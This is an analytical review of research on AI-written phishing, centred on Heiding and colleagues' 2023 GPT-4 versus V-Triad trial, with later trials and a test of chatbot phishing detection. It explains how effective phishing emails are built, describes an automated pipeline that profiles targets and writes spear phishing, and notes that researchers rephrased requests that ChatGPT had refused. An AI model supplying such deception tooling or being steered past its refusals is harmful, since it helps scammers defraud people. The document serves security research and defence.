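# Heiding and colleagues' study of GPT-4 and expert-designed phishing emails

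## What the study asked and how the emails were made

In a 2023 experiment, phishing emails written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, drew clicks from 30 to 44% of recipients. Emails that researchers wrote by hand using a set of rules called the V-Triad drew clicks from 69 to 79%. Hybrid emails, which GPT-4 wrote under V-Triad guidance, drew clicks from 43 to 81%, a range that overlaps both of the others.

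In *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2024) reported the experiment, tested how well language models recognise phishing, and estimated how AI changes an attacker's costs. Fredrik Heiding was a research fellow at Harvard, finishing a doctorate at the Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, was also at Harvard, and Jeremy Bernstein and Peter Park were at MIT. The remaining author, Arun Vishwanath of the Avant Research Group, devised the V-Triad.

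Phishing means sending someone a deceptive message to make them click a link, hand over a password or pay money. It usually arrives as an authentic-looking email with a malicious link or attachment that appears harmless, according to the University at Buffalo's *Breakthrough in cybersecurity is no phish story* (2016). Spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient, such as a payment request that mentions a project the recipient is working on. Researchers usually score a phishing email by its click-through rate, the share of recipients who click the link. The 2023 trial measured only these clicks. In a real attack, clicking is often just the first step, since the victim may still have to type in a password or open a file.

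Before language models, attackers more or less had to choose between cheap phishing and effective phishing. Mass phishing cost almost nothing to send, but much of it was clumsy, with broken grammar or a story that made no sense. Spear phishing worked better but took far more labour, because someone had to research the target and write convincingly in the target's language. A model that produces fluent text on request removes most of the writing work and the need to know the language well.

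Heiding went further on Redefining CyberSecurity's *Hacking Humans Using LLMs with Fredrik Heiding* (2023), a podcast episode recorded before the conference where he presented the results. He expected badly written phishing to die out altogether because nobody would have a reason to write their own emails, though he called this a hypothesis. He also said that language models are good at producing text that appears real, whether or not it is true, which is most of what a phishing email needs. Heiding had come to the subject from hardware research, in which he broke into connected household devices, and companies kept telling him that their real trouble was their own employees.

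Still, fluency may not be enough, because a flawlessly written email can leave the reader wondering why it arrived. The study therefore compared GPT-4, a general-purpose model, with a method developed specifically from real phishing emails, and then tested the two together.

### The V-Triad

The rules come from Vishwanath's book *The Weakest Link*, which Cedarbaum (2023) reviewed for the legal and security site Lawfare in *Can Better Training Reduce the Success Rate of Phishing Attacks?* Vishwanath had worked on the problem for years by then, and had published an earlier model of why people fall for spear phishing while he was a communication professor at Buffalo.

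The V-Triad is based on the idea that people rarely analyse an email. They rely on visual cues and rules of thumb, and they have a rough sense of what is dangerous online, which Vishwanath calls their cyber risk beliefs. They become suspicious when something in a message clashes with those beliefs. People with strong media habits, who open and click more or less automatically, are especially easy to deceive. Each part of the V-Triad covers one way a message can avoid the clash.

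Credibility concerns how the message looks. A customer who receives a delivery notice in the courier's usual colours, addressed to them by name, glances at it and clicks, but might look more closely if the spelling were odd.

Compatibility, which Heiding and colleagues also call relevancy, is whether an email makes sense for its recipient at the time it arrives. They give the example of an email with a link to next semester's schedule. A student waiting for that schedule will probably open it, but a student at another university will ignore it, however genuine it looks.

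Customizability, which is harder to define, concerns whether an email or website behaves the way the user expects. Someone who signs in to an account on a new laptop doesn't question the usual notice about a new sign-in, because the service has always sent one.

The V-Triad's three categories overlap. Heiding and colleagues list the recipient's name under credibility in their general account, but count it under compatibility when they explain their own email. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) rename the categories visibility, vulnerability and volatility, though they still judge emails by credibility and relevance. Two people who followed the V-Triad could therefore write quite different emails, which matters when a trial tests just one. These inconsistencies don't make it a bad account of why people trust a message,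 and defenders can also use it to find where users should be more suspicious.

### Recruitment

The university's Institutional Review Board, the committee that vets research on human subjects, reviewed the plan before the team approached anyone. The researchers then put up flyers on and around university campuses and wrote to university mailing lists. The journal article doesn't name the university, but the conference white paper, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), identifies it as Harvard.

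Volunteers filled in a short survey about their leisure activities, the brands they had bought from lately, the newsletters they received, and which regular emails they liked or disliked. The researchers said they would use the answers to send "targeted marketing emails". They did not mention phishing, or that they would record who clicked. They considered the deception necessary because a warning would have made people more suspicious and skewed the result. Each participant would get a $5 Amazon gift card at the end.

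Bots also seem to have answered the survey. The team threw out every response that took less than 30 seconds; people typically needed four or five minutes. It checked that each email address matched the university the volunteer had given, and looked more closely at eleven people who had used private Gmail addresses. Two had signed up twice. That left 112 participants, within the range of 100 to 125 that the team had calculated beforehand, assuming the differences between the emails would be large.

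The survey was less useful for personalisation than the team had presumably hoped. More than 60% of participants named Amazon as a recent purchase, but Amazon was one of the examples in the question, and the researchers acknowledge that the examples shaped the answers. The other answers were scattered. To compare the emails fairly, the researchers used one theme for everybody. They chose Starbucks, partly because new Starbucks cafés had just opened in the area. The paper lists Starbucks at "more than 5%" of participants, and the next group up starts at 15%, so most recipients got an email about a brand they had not mentioned.

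The trial used a lightly personalised form of spear phishing. In their 2026 paper, Heiding and colleagues class it as semi-personalised, meaning that the sender knows where someone studies or works but nothing about their current projects or acquaintances. The participants supplied this information themselves, so GPT-4 played no part in gathering it.

### The four emails

A spreadsheet function randomly assigned the participants to four equal groups of about 28 people. In the white paper, Heiding and colleagues call the design factorial, meaning that it varies two or more factors in combination, in this case GPT-4 and the V-Triad. One group received an email made with neither, one with GPT-4 alone, one with the V-Triad alone and one with both. Everyone in a group got the same text, apart from details such as their name.

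For the control group, the team used an existing scam email aimed at Starbucks customers, which the security-training company KnowBe4 had featured on its blog. It represented the ordinary phishing that people already get.

The GPT-4 email offered a $25 Starbucks gift card. The researchers tried several requests, some of which ChatGPT refused, before they chose one, so "fully automated" describes only the writing. The printed example greets the recipient by first name and mentions a button for claiming the card, but it omits the university's name. The researchers noticed the omission and remark that a minor correction fixed it in the hybrid email. They kept the uncorrected version for the GPT-4 group, which is defensible if the aim is to see what the model does unaided, but this put the email at a disadvantage that any moderately careful attacker would have removed.

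The team designed the V-Triad email to meet three criteria. For credibility, they added a logo, shortened the text and cleaned up the language. For compatibility, they included the recipient's name, the university and the Starbucks theme. For customizability, they added an unsubscribe link and a button for claiming the gift card, both common features of commercial newsletters. The offer also expired at the end of July, while the GPT-4 email gave no expiry date.

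The hybrid email began as GPT-4 text. Guided by the V-Triad, the researchers asked for drafts of various lengths until one read well and clearly mentioned both the university and the gift card. They then added a logo, and the email also had an expiry date. The human contribution was therefore quite modest, though it required knowing what to look for.

In the journal article, the authors attribute the handmade email to "human experts", who were the researchers themselves, including the man who devised the V-Triad. At the same point in the earlier white paper, they had written "specialized human models", using "model" to mean a set of rules like the V-Triad. The older phrase describes the comparison better, because GPT-4 was compared with one email from a research team that knew this method unusually well, while "human experts" may suggest a panel of professional phishers.

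All four emails came from one researcher's personal Gmail account, under a display name that suggested a Starbucks summer promotion. A footer in each disclosed that it was part of a research study and did not come from Starbucks. The researchers expected few people to read that far, and only one participant mentioned the footer afterwards. Anyone who had not clicked received the same email again three days later. Those who clicked landed directly on a debriefing page and could explain what had persuaded them. The others got the same question about a week after the first emails.

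The volunteers were all expecting a gift card from a university study when they received an email offering a gift card. This probably raised the clicks in every group. It may have raised them more for the V-Triad and hybrid emails, because they named the university, but the study's design provides no way to check this.

### Publication history

Heiding presented the study at Black Hat USA, a large security conference in Las Vegas. ITSPmagazine (2023) listed the conference's main days as 9 and 10 August 2023. The authors released a preprint the same month. The white paper for the talk has four authors and no section on costs. The journal version, published in *IEEE Access* on 11 March 2024, adds Park as fifth author and includes the cost estimates. The participants and headline click rates are the same in the white paper and the journal version.

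An earlier abstract, which Redefining CyberSecurity reproduced alongside the podcast, differs more from the published study. In it, the authors reported a sample of 200 people, which would have meant 50 in each group. They also planned to train GPT-4 on a cybercrime dataset from Cambridge before testing whether it could detect phishing. In the published study, they tested chatbots without that training and left it for future work.

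In the same abstract, the authors predicted that GPT-4's emails would draw about as many clicks as the V-Triad emails, and they were wrong. This counts a little in the study's favour, because the team included the V-Triad's inventor and readers might otherwise suspect it of arranging for the V-Triad to win.

Heiding and colleagues describe the participants as "randomly selected" in both the early abstract and the white paper, but in the journal abstract they write only that they recruited participants. The later wording is right, because these were people around a university who had answered a flyer or an email offering a $5 gift card. The only thing decided at random was which of the four emails each person received.

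## What the click rates show and how far they can be trusted

Heiding and colleagues calculated two click rates for each email, and the ranges in their abstract run from one to the other.

| Email | Click rate, all recipients | Click rate, active participants only |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| Hybrid | 43% | 81% |

Both figures in a range like 43–81% come from the same clicks. The researchers divided the clicks by the number of people who got the email for the lower figure, and by the number of active participants, meaning those who either clicked or answered the survey afterwards, for the higher one. The range is therefore not a confidence interval, which would show how uncertain a rate is because the sample is small. In *AI's Role in Cybersecurity*, on KnowBe4's blog, Sjouwerman (2023) mistook the higher set of figures for "another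 version of the test", but there was only one test.

The researchers did the second calculation because some participants may never have seen the phishing emails. Only 77 of the 112 participants answered the final emails and claimed their gift card, although everyone had said at the start that they wanted it and the reminder explained that this offer was real. The others may have rarely checked their email, as some participants said they did. People who never saw a phishing email didn't resist it, so it makes sense to leave them out.

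The researchers counted anyone who clicked as active, whatever they did afterwards, but counted someone who didn't click as active only if they answered a survey about a week later. Limiting the click rates to active participants therefore excludes only people who didn't click, so it can raise a rate but never lower it. Some of the people excluded may have opened the email, recognised a scam and then ignored the next message about a gift card too.

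### Working back to the counts

The article's text gives percentages but no counts. The counts below are reconstructed from the rounded percentages, which is feasible because the groups were so small that few whole numbers fit. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the click rate among all recipients, calculated with the Wilson method, which Heiding and colleagues adopted in their 2026 paper.

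| Email | Recipients | Clicked | Didn't click but answered | Silent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 26 | 5 | 13 | 8 | 9–38% |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 16–48% |
| V-Triad | 29 | 19 | 5 | 5 | 47–80% |
| Hybrid | 30 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 27–61% |

The groups add up to 112, as they should. The V-Triad row is the least certain, because the article gives its click rate as 69% in the abstract and 66% in the cost estimates. Out of 29 people, 20 clicks would make 69% and 19 would make 66%. Nineteen clicks also match the published 79% among active participants (19 of 24), but the whole study would then have 76 active participants, one fewer than the 77 who answered. Twenty clicks would bring the total to 77 but make the rate among active participants 80% (20 of 25). One of the published figures is probably off by one person.

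Groups of 27, 23, 32 and 30, with 5, 7, 22 and 13 clicks, would also match every percentage in the abstract, but these groups are much less even, and the article describes four equal groups. The tests below give much the same results with either set.

The hybrid email's click rate depends heavily on whether people who neither clicked nor answered the survey are counted. Thirteen of the 30 recipients clicked, or 43%. Of the 17 who didn't, only three answered the survey. Excluding the other 14 leaves 13 clicks among 16 active participants, or 81%. The same step removes only five people from the V-Triad group, so its rate rises far less.

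Nobody knows why so many hybrid recipients did not respond. Random assignment should have spread the people who rarely check email fairly evenly, and at most five in the V-Triad group can have missed their email without the study recording it. If about five hybrid recipients missed theirs too, 13 of the remaining 25 clicked, which is 52%. The other hybrid recipients who did not respond may have seen the email and distrusted it. It told students to sign in with their HarvardKey, the university's own login, whereas the V-Triad email invited them to sign in or create an account. Chance could also explain part of the difference. Whatever the reason, the rates for all recipients are safer to compare, because they keep the groups as random assignment made them.

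### Which differences hold up

A two-proportion z-test estimates the probability (p) that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if two emails worked equally well. For the V-Triad and GPT-4 emails, p is between 0.003 and 0.007 among all recipients, depending on whether the V-Triad email drew 20 clicks or 19. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. Four emails make six possible pairs, and a simple correction for six comparisons lowers that threshold to about 0.008, which is still above p for all recipients. Among active participants only, p is about 0.02, which is below 0.05 but above the corrected threshold.

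The GPT-4 email got eight clicks, against five for the control email, an ordinary scam. The p-value for that difference is about 0.4, or 0.5 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better. The study therefore provides decent evidence that the GPT-4 email did worse than the expert-designed one, but hardly any that it did better than the control. A sample this small could easily miss a real difference, so the result doesn't show that the GPT-4 email and the control are equally effective.

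The authors defend their sample size with a power calculation they made beforehand. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting a "large" effect, but the text doesn't give a figure for "large". With 28 people in each group, a study has that chance only if the click rate rises from 19% to roughly 54% or more. Detecting a rise from 19% to 30% as reliably would take about 265 people per group. The calculation is a fair defense of the V-Triad result against doubts about sample size, but it doesn't support the comparison between GPT-4 and the control.

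The study varied two factors, use of the V-Triad and use of GPT-4, so each can also be assessed using all 112 people. The two emails made with the V-Triad drew clicks from 32 of 59 recipients (54%), against 13 of 53 (25%) for the two made without it (p is about 0.001). The two emails made with GPT-4 drew clicks from 21 of 57 recipients (37%), against 24 of 55 (44%) for the two made without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The V-Triad, or something that came with it, accounted for most of the difference in click rates in this trial.

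### Did the hybrid match the experts?

Heiding and colleagues write in the journal article's introduction that the semi-automated approach did "as well or better than humans", but in the conclusions they write that it did "almost as well or better than the V-Triad alone".

Among all recipients, the hybrid email's click rate was 22 to 26 percentage points lower than the V-Triad email's, with p between 0.05 and 0.09. This is too weak to prove that the hybrid was worse, but it is also poor evidence that the two were equal. Calling the hybrid "better" depends on counting only active participants, among whom it led by 81% to 79%. That method excludes nearly half of the hybrid's recipients, and one fewer click would have put the hybrid at 75%, behind the V-Triad.

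Heiding and colleagues also conclude that language models are "significantly more effective" with a little manual help. They had predicted this before the trial, in the abstract that Redefining CyberSecurity reproduced. The hybrid email did beat the unaided GPT-4 email, both among all recipients (p of about 0.3) and among active participants (p of about 0.03). The prediction may well be right, but this trial only weakly supports it.

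Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024) simplify the result further in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, a *Harvard Business Review* article for managers. They give single click rates of 37% for GPT-4, 74% for the V-Triad and 62% for the hybrid, which are the midpoints of the published ranges. Each midpoint averages a rate among all recipients with a rate among active participants, so it describes neither group. The article doesn't mention that there were two calculations.

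Its opening is more misleading. Heiding and colleagues state there that 60% of participants fell victim to "AI-automated" phishing, and that this is comparable to what human experts achieve. The only figure near 60% is for the hybrid emails, which they later call "semi-automated". The emails they label "automated" had a click rate of 37%, half the V-Triad's. A manager who read only the opening would wrongly think that GPT-4 had matched the experts without help.

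### One email per group

Even if the gap between the V-Triad and GPT-4 emails is real, it comes from comparing one email of each kind. Besides their authorship, the emails differed in details such as the logo, the deadline and the university's name. The trial can't show how large the gap would have been if both emails had contained the same details.

Such details can matter a lot. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing* cites a study in which a credit card scam deceived 0.3% of targets and a scam about course registration deceived 37%. Schneier himself had warned about this a few months before the results came out, writing with Raghavan in *LLMs and Phishing* (2023) that experiments comparing ChatGPT's phishing emails with ordinary spam would probably "vary wildly based on the details".

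In Heiding and colleagues' follow-up trial, a formatting error expanded the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who got the faulty version clicked. With so few people this may be luck, but such a high click rate is surprising for a faulty email. Testing several different emails from each source would have shown how much the rates vary between drafts.

Heiding and colleagues used only one language model, GPT-4. They argue that other well-known models write similarly enough for the result to apply to them too, and they print four models' answers to the same request for comparison. The similarity is some evidence for this, but they didn't send the other models' emails to anyone.

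Heiding and colleagues respond to objections mainly by saying that they were interested in the relative differences between groups. Eight participants found it odd that a Starbucks offer hadn't come from a company address, but all four emails came from the same address. The researchers accept that the footer disclosing the study might have encouraged some people to click and led others to ignore the email, but they think it affected every group alike.

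This reply counts against the suggestion that the sender or the footer created the gap. It would fail only if either one affected some emails more than others, for instance if a private Gmail address looked stranger above a polished design with a logo. That is possible, but it would probably have reduced clicks on the V-Triad email, which still did best. The reply doesn't apply to the logo, the deadline or the university's name, because those differed between groups.

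The click rates are not reliable estimates of what would happen in a real attack. The participants were expecting a gift card, and those who didn't click got a second chance. In their cost estimates, Heiding and colleagues say that arbitrary phishing emails probably draw fewer clicks in real life than the 19% they measured. They also say that participants who knew each other may have talked about the emails. Nobody who answered the survey mentioned this, but 35 people never answered it.

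Finally, the researchers measured only clicks. Heiding and colleagues later explained that phishing studies tend to stop there because nobody has a credible estimate of how often a click leads to a payoff. More clicks don't necessarily mean more payoffs. Schneier and Raghavan recount the researcher Cormac Herley's explanation that scammers kept sending absurd emails about Nigerian royalty because an obvious scam puts off everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer wastes less time on people who would back out before paying. For that kind of fraud, an email with a lower click rate could be more profitable. Clicks are a better guide for attacks in which the victim only has to open a page or enter a password.

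### What participants said

Heiding and colleagues sorted people's reasons for clicking or not clicking into six categories: presentation, language and formatting, the call to action, the reasoning, the targeting and the sender. Each category had a favourable and an unfavourable side.

Participants often cited the same feature as a reason to trust an email and as a reason to suspect it. One person clicked because "I wanted the reward and appreciated the gift", while another objected that "The company would never give away things for free". A Starbucks customer thought it natural to hear from the company. Others praised an email because it seemed reasonable and had no errors.

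These explanations deserve some caution because participants may have been rationalising. Those who clicked already knew about the study when they answered, and the rest were recalling what they had done about a week earlier. Heiding and colleagues similarly note that the eight who criticised the sender's address may have gone back to check it only because the survey asked.

Heiding and colleagues conclude from the contradictory answers that a one-size-fits-all approach to phishing is ineffective and that attackers and trainers must both personalise what they do. The answers do show that no offer appeals to everyone, but the V-Triad email was itself close to one-size-fits-all, and about two-thirds of its recipients clicked.

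## Later trials with human recipients

Two later trials had different results on whether experts still write better phishing emails than AI. In a 2024 follow-up with 101 people, automated and expert-written emails had the same click rate, but the AI had far more information about each recipient than the experts did. In a much larger trial at TU Braunschweig, a German university, emails by a researcher with the same information as the AI got more than twice the click rate of the AI's emails, but the trial used small models.

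### The 2024 trial

Heiding and colleagues recruited volunteers and randomly assigned them to groups much as they had in 2023, but asked only for their affiliation and field of work. For the two AI groups, OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each person and compiled a profile, which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write an email. In the hybrid group, two of the researchers could correct the profile or the text before the email went out.

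| Email | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% |
| Hybrid | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The article gives the count for the expert emails, and the published percentages imply the others.

The most solid result is that all three kinds of tailored email beat the control, a spam email about a research workshop that charged a fee (p ≈ 0.001 for each). Even emails that nobody had corrected beat it by a wide margin, whereas GPT-4's email in 2023 had not clearly beaten ordinary phishing.

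The tie between the AI and the experts is much weaker evidence. With about 25 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends roughly 28 percentage points either way. That rules out a gap as large as the 36 to 39 points found among all recipients in 2023, but the experts could still have been 25 points better or worse.

A larger problem is that the two sides had different information. The experts, again the researchers themselves, wrote one email for their whole group of recipients. It appeared to come from an esteemed researcher at a top university offering a few places on a cross-disciplinary project, which they kept broad to suit everyone. The AI emails could refer to a recipient's own projects and interests. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and call the AI emails hyper-personalised and the expert email semi-personalised. In the survey afterwards,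 about 40% of respondents in the two AI groups said that the personalisation had made them trust the email, against about 20% in the expert group.

This comparison is reasonable for estimating what an attacker can do with little effort, since few attackers would research every target by hand. But it doesn't show that Claude writes phishing emails as well as an expert does, because the experts might have done considerably better with the same profiles.

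The "fully automated" emails also relied on some expert help. Heiding and colleagues wrote and repeatedly tested a prompt template of more than 2,000 characters, which drew on the V-Triad and on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence, such as authority and scarcity. The automated emails are therefore closer to the 2023 hybrid than to the 2023 GPT-4 email, and better models don't fully explain the rise in click rate from 30% to 54%. The click rate for the expert emails fell from 69% to 54%. These emails used a different offer and no logo this time, so the tie may be partly due to a less effective expert email.

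As further evidence of progress, Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of the AI emails from 2024 needed no changes, compared with 25% of those from 2023. Every 2023 percentage in the comparison is a multiple of 25, which suggests that they rated only about four emails from that year.

The formatting error in 11 of the expert emails, which extended the link through the last 25 words of the message, may also have affected the tie. Eight of the 11 people who got this version clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who got the correct one (38%). Chance could explain the difference (p ≈ 0.12, Fisher's exact test), but if the longer link did attract clicks, a correctly formatted expert email would probably have done worse than the AI. The experts may also have lost clicks because they knew less about their targets. The trial is too small to estimate either effect.

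### The Braunschweig trial

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) gave the human and the AI the same information. They sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig as part of the university's regular, mandatory security training.

Czybik and colleagues first searched the web for each employee's email address. They found public information about 4,010 people but none about the other 3,731, so they could send this second group only generic emails. They randomly assigned half of the group a human-written email and the other half an AI-written one.

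From the 4,010 people with public information, the researchers randomly chose 100 to receive spear phishing emails written by a human. They sorted the rest into three groups of nearly equal size by the length of the profile the AI had compiled. Within each group, 200 randomly chosen people got a generic email, to show how people with public information respond to ordinary phishing. The remaining 3,310 got spear phishing emails written by the AI.

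The AI system took the first five search results for each address, extracted the relevant facts, compiled a profile, chose a suitable fictitious sender and wrote the email. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and ran on a single graphics processor. Czybik and colleagues wanted to imitate an attacker who avoids commercial AI services for secrecy, and the university's privacy requirements also ruled those services out.

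A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the human-written emails. For each target, the researcher spent five minutes reading five websites and two minutes writing, so the 100 emails took nearly 12 hours. The researcher chose from the same fictitious senders as the AI, so the topics were similar.

For the generic emails, the team adapted a password-reset message from the university's earlier training and had GPT-4o write an invitation to a staff survey.

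A week before the first phishing emails, all employees received a message announcing the training. It included a link to teaching material and instructions to delete anything suspicious, but not the dates. The emails then went out over two weeks, and the university let them through its spam filter.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Published click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing, AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
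| Spear phishing, human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The 10.0% is a share of the 3,310 emails sent. The other three rates are shares of the emails delivered, and calculated that way, this one would be 10.4%.

Only 99 people received the human-written spear phishing emails, but the difference between their click rate and the AI's is too large to explain by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the human-written emails runs from about 17% to 34%, and even the lower end is well above the AI's rate. Differences between the recipients are also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers drew the 100 at random from everyone with public information. The human wrote a separate email for each person, so the result doesn't depend on a single text, as it did in 2023.

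Still, this compared one skilled person with small models. Czybik and colleagues think the main weakness of the AI emails was the quality of the profiles, and ChatGPT produced better profiles when they tried it on a few consenting people. They treat the human result as an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve. That seems unjustified, since a model could in principle do better than a person with seven minutes per target.

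The advance warning probably lowered click rates. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked more often when nobody had warned them. The warning may partly explain why the rates are so far below those in Heiding and colleagues' trials, where volunteers had agreed to receive marketing emails. It doesn't explain the difference between the human and the AI, because everyone got the same warning.

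#### How much did personalisation help?

Czybik and colleagues report that AI spear phishing almost tripled the click rate of generic phishing. The figure is 2.4 times in *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, the institute where several of them work. In both comparisons, most of the generic emails went to people with no public information, who may differ from the other recipients in their jobs and how often they check email.

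The 600 people who had public information available but got generic emails provide a fairer comparison. Of the 547 whose email arrived, 32 (5.9%) clicked. The click rate for AI spear phishing was about 1.8 times as high. This is still a substantial effect and unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001), but it is well short of triple. The password-reset email also resembled messages from earlier training, so some employees may have recognised it.

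#### Why the best-documented people clicked least

People with the longest online profiles clicked on 6.3% of the AI's emails, compared with 12.1% for the middle group and 12.7% for those with the shortest profiles. The AI might have been expected to do best against people with a lot of information online.

Czybik and colleagues attribute this to how the models handled the information. The models reused facts almost word for word when they had only a few, and the emails stayed short and specific. With a lot of text, they paraphrased more, dropped details and moved on to other topics, so the emails became less personal.

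Their measurements support the first half of this account better than the second. Profiles built from more material shared less vocabulary with their sources. But the median share of a profile's words that appeared in the email was 17% for the longest profiles and 18% for the others, so emails based on the longest profiles probably contained more profile words in total. These emails also strayed from the profile's main topics slightly more often, but that difference seems small compared with the halved click rate.

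The recipients may also be part of the explanation. People with long public profiles presumably include many professors, who often receive conference invitations and requests to collaborate, and the AI mostly wrote emails of that kind. This group clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else with public information, which suggests that they weren't more careful in general. But the generic emails were a password reset and a staff survey, so the results don't show whether the group had learned to ignore unsolicited conference invitations.

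### Other trials in organisations

Other researchers have compared AI and human phishing emails without personalising them in any depth. In an early trial in 2023, IBM's security team sent both kinds to a healthcare company's employees. The human-written email had a click rate of 14%, compared with 11% for ChatGPT's.

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, reported a much larger test, on 9,129 employees of a public university. Lateral phishing comes from inside an organisation, usually from a colleague's account that the attacker has taken over. The team gave GPT-4 and a communications professional identical instructions for three situations: a supervisor asks for information about professional development, the university takes reservations for eclipse glasses, and an unknown colleague offers a remote job.

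GPT-4's emails were as effective as the professional's overall, and significantly more effective in the eclipse scenario. This is better evidence of parity than the 2024 trial, because GPT-4 and the professional had equal information about the recipients.

But the trial by Bethany and colleagues tests a narrower skill. The researchers chose the scenarios, drawing on attacks that the university's security team had seen, and then lightly edited the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency. This helps to isolate the effect of the wording. However, much of what the V-Triad teaches is how to choose a sender and a reason for writing that the recipient will accept, and the researchers had made most of those choices for both GPT-4 and the professional. The professional was also an expert in communication, not specifically in phishing.

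In *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025) tested conventional, QR-code and AI-written phishing on employees of three organisations. According to Czybik and colleagues, the study had 36,699 participants, click rates passed 30% in some of the smaller companies, and the AI emails sometimes did better than the conventional ones. The AI emails were not tailored to individuals, so the study can show that AI is good enough for mass phishing but not whether it matches an expert at spear phishing.

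### Ratings instead of clicks

Some researchers ask people to judge messages instead of secretly recording whether they click. This avoids deceiving anyone and lets each person compare several messages, but people examining a message closely may behave differently from people going through their inbox.

In September 2026, KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* cited one such study, from Brigham Young University, as evidence that AI-generated messages "fooled people" 28% of the time, compared with 21% for human-written ones. The Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) gave the same account but added that the recipients had ranked the messages.

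In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024) gave each of 25 people 12 printed text messages, six written by GPT-4 and six by students. The participants ranked the messages and marked the point above which they would intend to click. The 28% and 21% are the shares of messages above that mark, so they measure intended clicks rather than actual ones.

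The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147). Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3 points in the students' favour to 16 points in GPT-4's favour, and Francia and colleagues conclude that they established neither a difference nor equivalence. KSL also reports that the AI matched or outperformed humans in 80% of cases. By the paper's count of intended clicks, the figure is 72%, because GPT-4 did better with 12 of the 25 participants and tied with six. By the same count, the students matched or outperformed GPT-4 with 13 participants.

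The study gave GPT-4 and the human writers the same information and instructions. However, the human writers were 99 undergraduates who had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages for extra course credit, so even a clear win for GPT-4 would have shown only that it beat hurried novices. The results by topic are more useful. Participants put 38% of the messages about their job above the mark, but only 19% of those about a hobby and 17% of those about something they had posted on social media.

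### Comparing the trials

| Trial | AI | Human author | Personal information | Measure | AI against human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 trial | GPT-4 | Researchers using the V-Triad | Little, and much the same for both | Clicks | 30% against 69% |
| 2024 trial | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Researchers using the V-Triad | Detailed profiles for the AI only | Clicks | 54% against 54% |
| Braunschweig | Local models of 3 to 14 billion parameters | One phishing researcher | The same for both | Clicks | 10% against 24% |
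| Bethany and colleagues | GPT-4 | One communications professional | Almost none for either | Clicks and data entered | About equal |
| Francia and colleagues | GPT-4 | 99 students | The same for both | Stated intention to click | 28% against 21%, not significant |

The percentages are comparable only within a row, because the recipients, the warnings and the offers differed so much between trials.

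Phishing specialists outperformed the AI in both trials where they had roughly the same information, the 2023 trial and the Braunschweig trial. The AI matched the human authors when it had detailed profiles and the specialists didn't, or when the human author was not a phishing specialist. This suggests that expertise still gave some advantage over these models, but the evidence comes from only a few trials, each with one or a few human authors or a weak human baseline.

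The models are also old or small by the standards of late 2026. None of these trials compares one of today's most capable models with phishing experts given the same information, so the experts' advantage may already have disappeared.

Research on conversation gives some reason to think that AI can be more persuasive than people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) describes a romance-scam study by researchers at four universities, in which chatbots built trust better than people did. The chatbots persuaded 46% of their targets to install an app, compared with 18% for human scammers, according to Gaetano (2026) in *Study finds bots more effective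 scammers than humans*. However, a chatbot can adjust to each reply, while the emails in the phishing trials had to persuade recipients without any exchange.

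## Detection tests and cost estimates

Heiding and colleagues' detection tests and cost estimates used no new human participants. The best models recognised most phishing emails when the researchers asked directly whether an email was suspicious, but they tested too few legitimate emails to show that a model would work as a filter. The cost estimates support the view that AI makes personalised phishing cheaper, although several of the figures rest on doubtful assumptions.

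### The 20-email test

In the 2024 article, Heiding and colleagues gave 20 emails to each of four chatbots: ChatGPT running GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard, and ChatLLaMA, which used Meta's LLaMA 2. The set included four control emails, four by GPT-4, four made with the V-Triad, four hybrids, and four real marketing emails from the researchers' inboxes. The chatbots received only the text, without logos.

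The researchers asked what the intention of each email was. They also asked a primed question about how likely the email was to be suspicious.

Claude did best. When asked only for the intention, it recognised 75% of the control emails but only 25% of both the GPT-4 emails and the hybrids. When given the primed question, it again recognised 75% of the control emails, and 100% of the other three kinds. There were only four emails of each kind, so 25% is one email, but Claude went from recognising two of the eight GPT-4 and hybrid emails to recognising all eight, which is unlikely to be luck (p ≈ 0.03, sign test).

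Four legitimate emails are too few to show whether the primed question also makes a model more likely to flag harmless emails as suspicious. A model that wrongly flagged a third of all legitimate email would still have about a one in five chance of getting all four right.

Bard and ChatLLaMA could also give quite different answers to the same question, even in a fresh conversation. When the researchers kept asking Bard in one conversation whether anything might be suspicious, its estimate often rose by 10 to 20% each time, eventually reaching 100% even for harmless emails.

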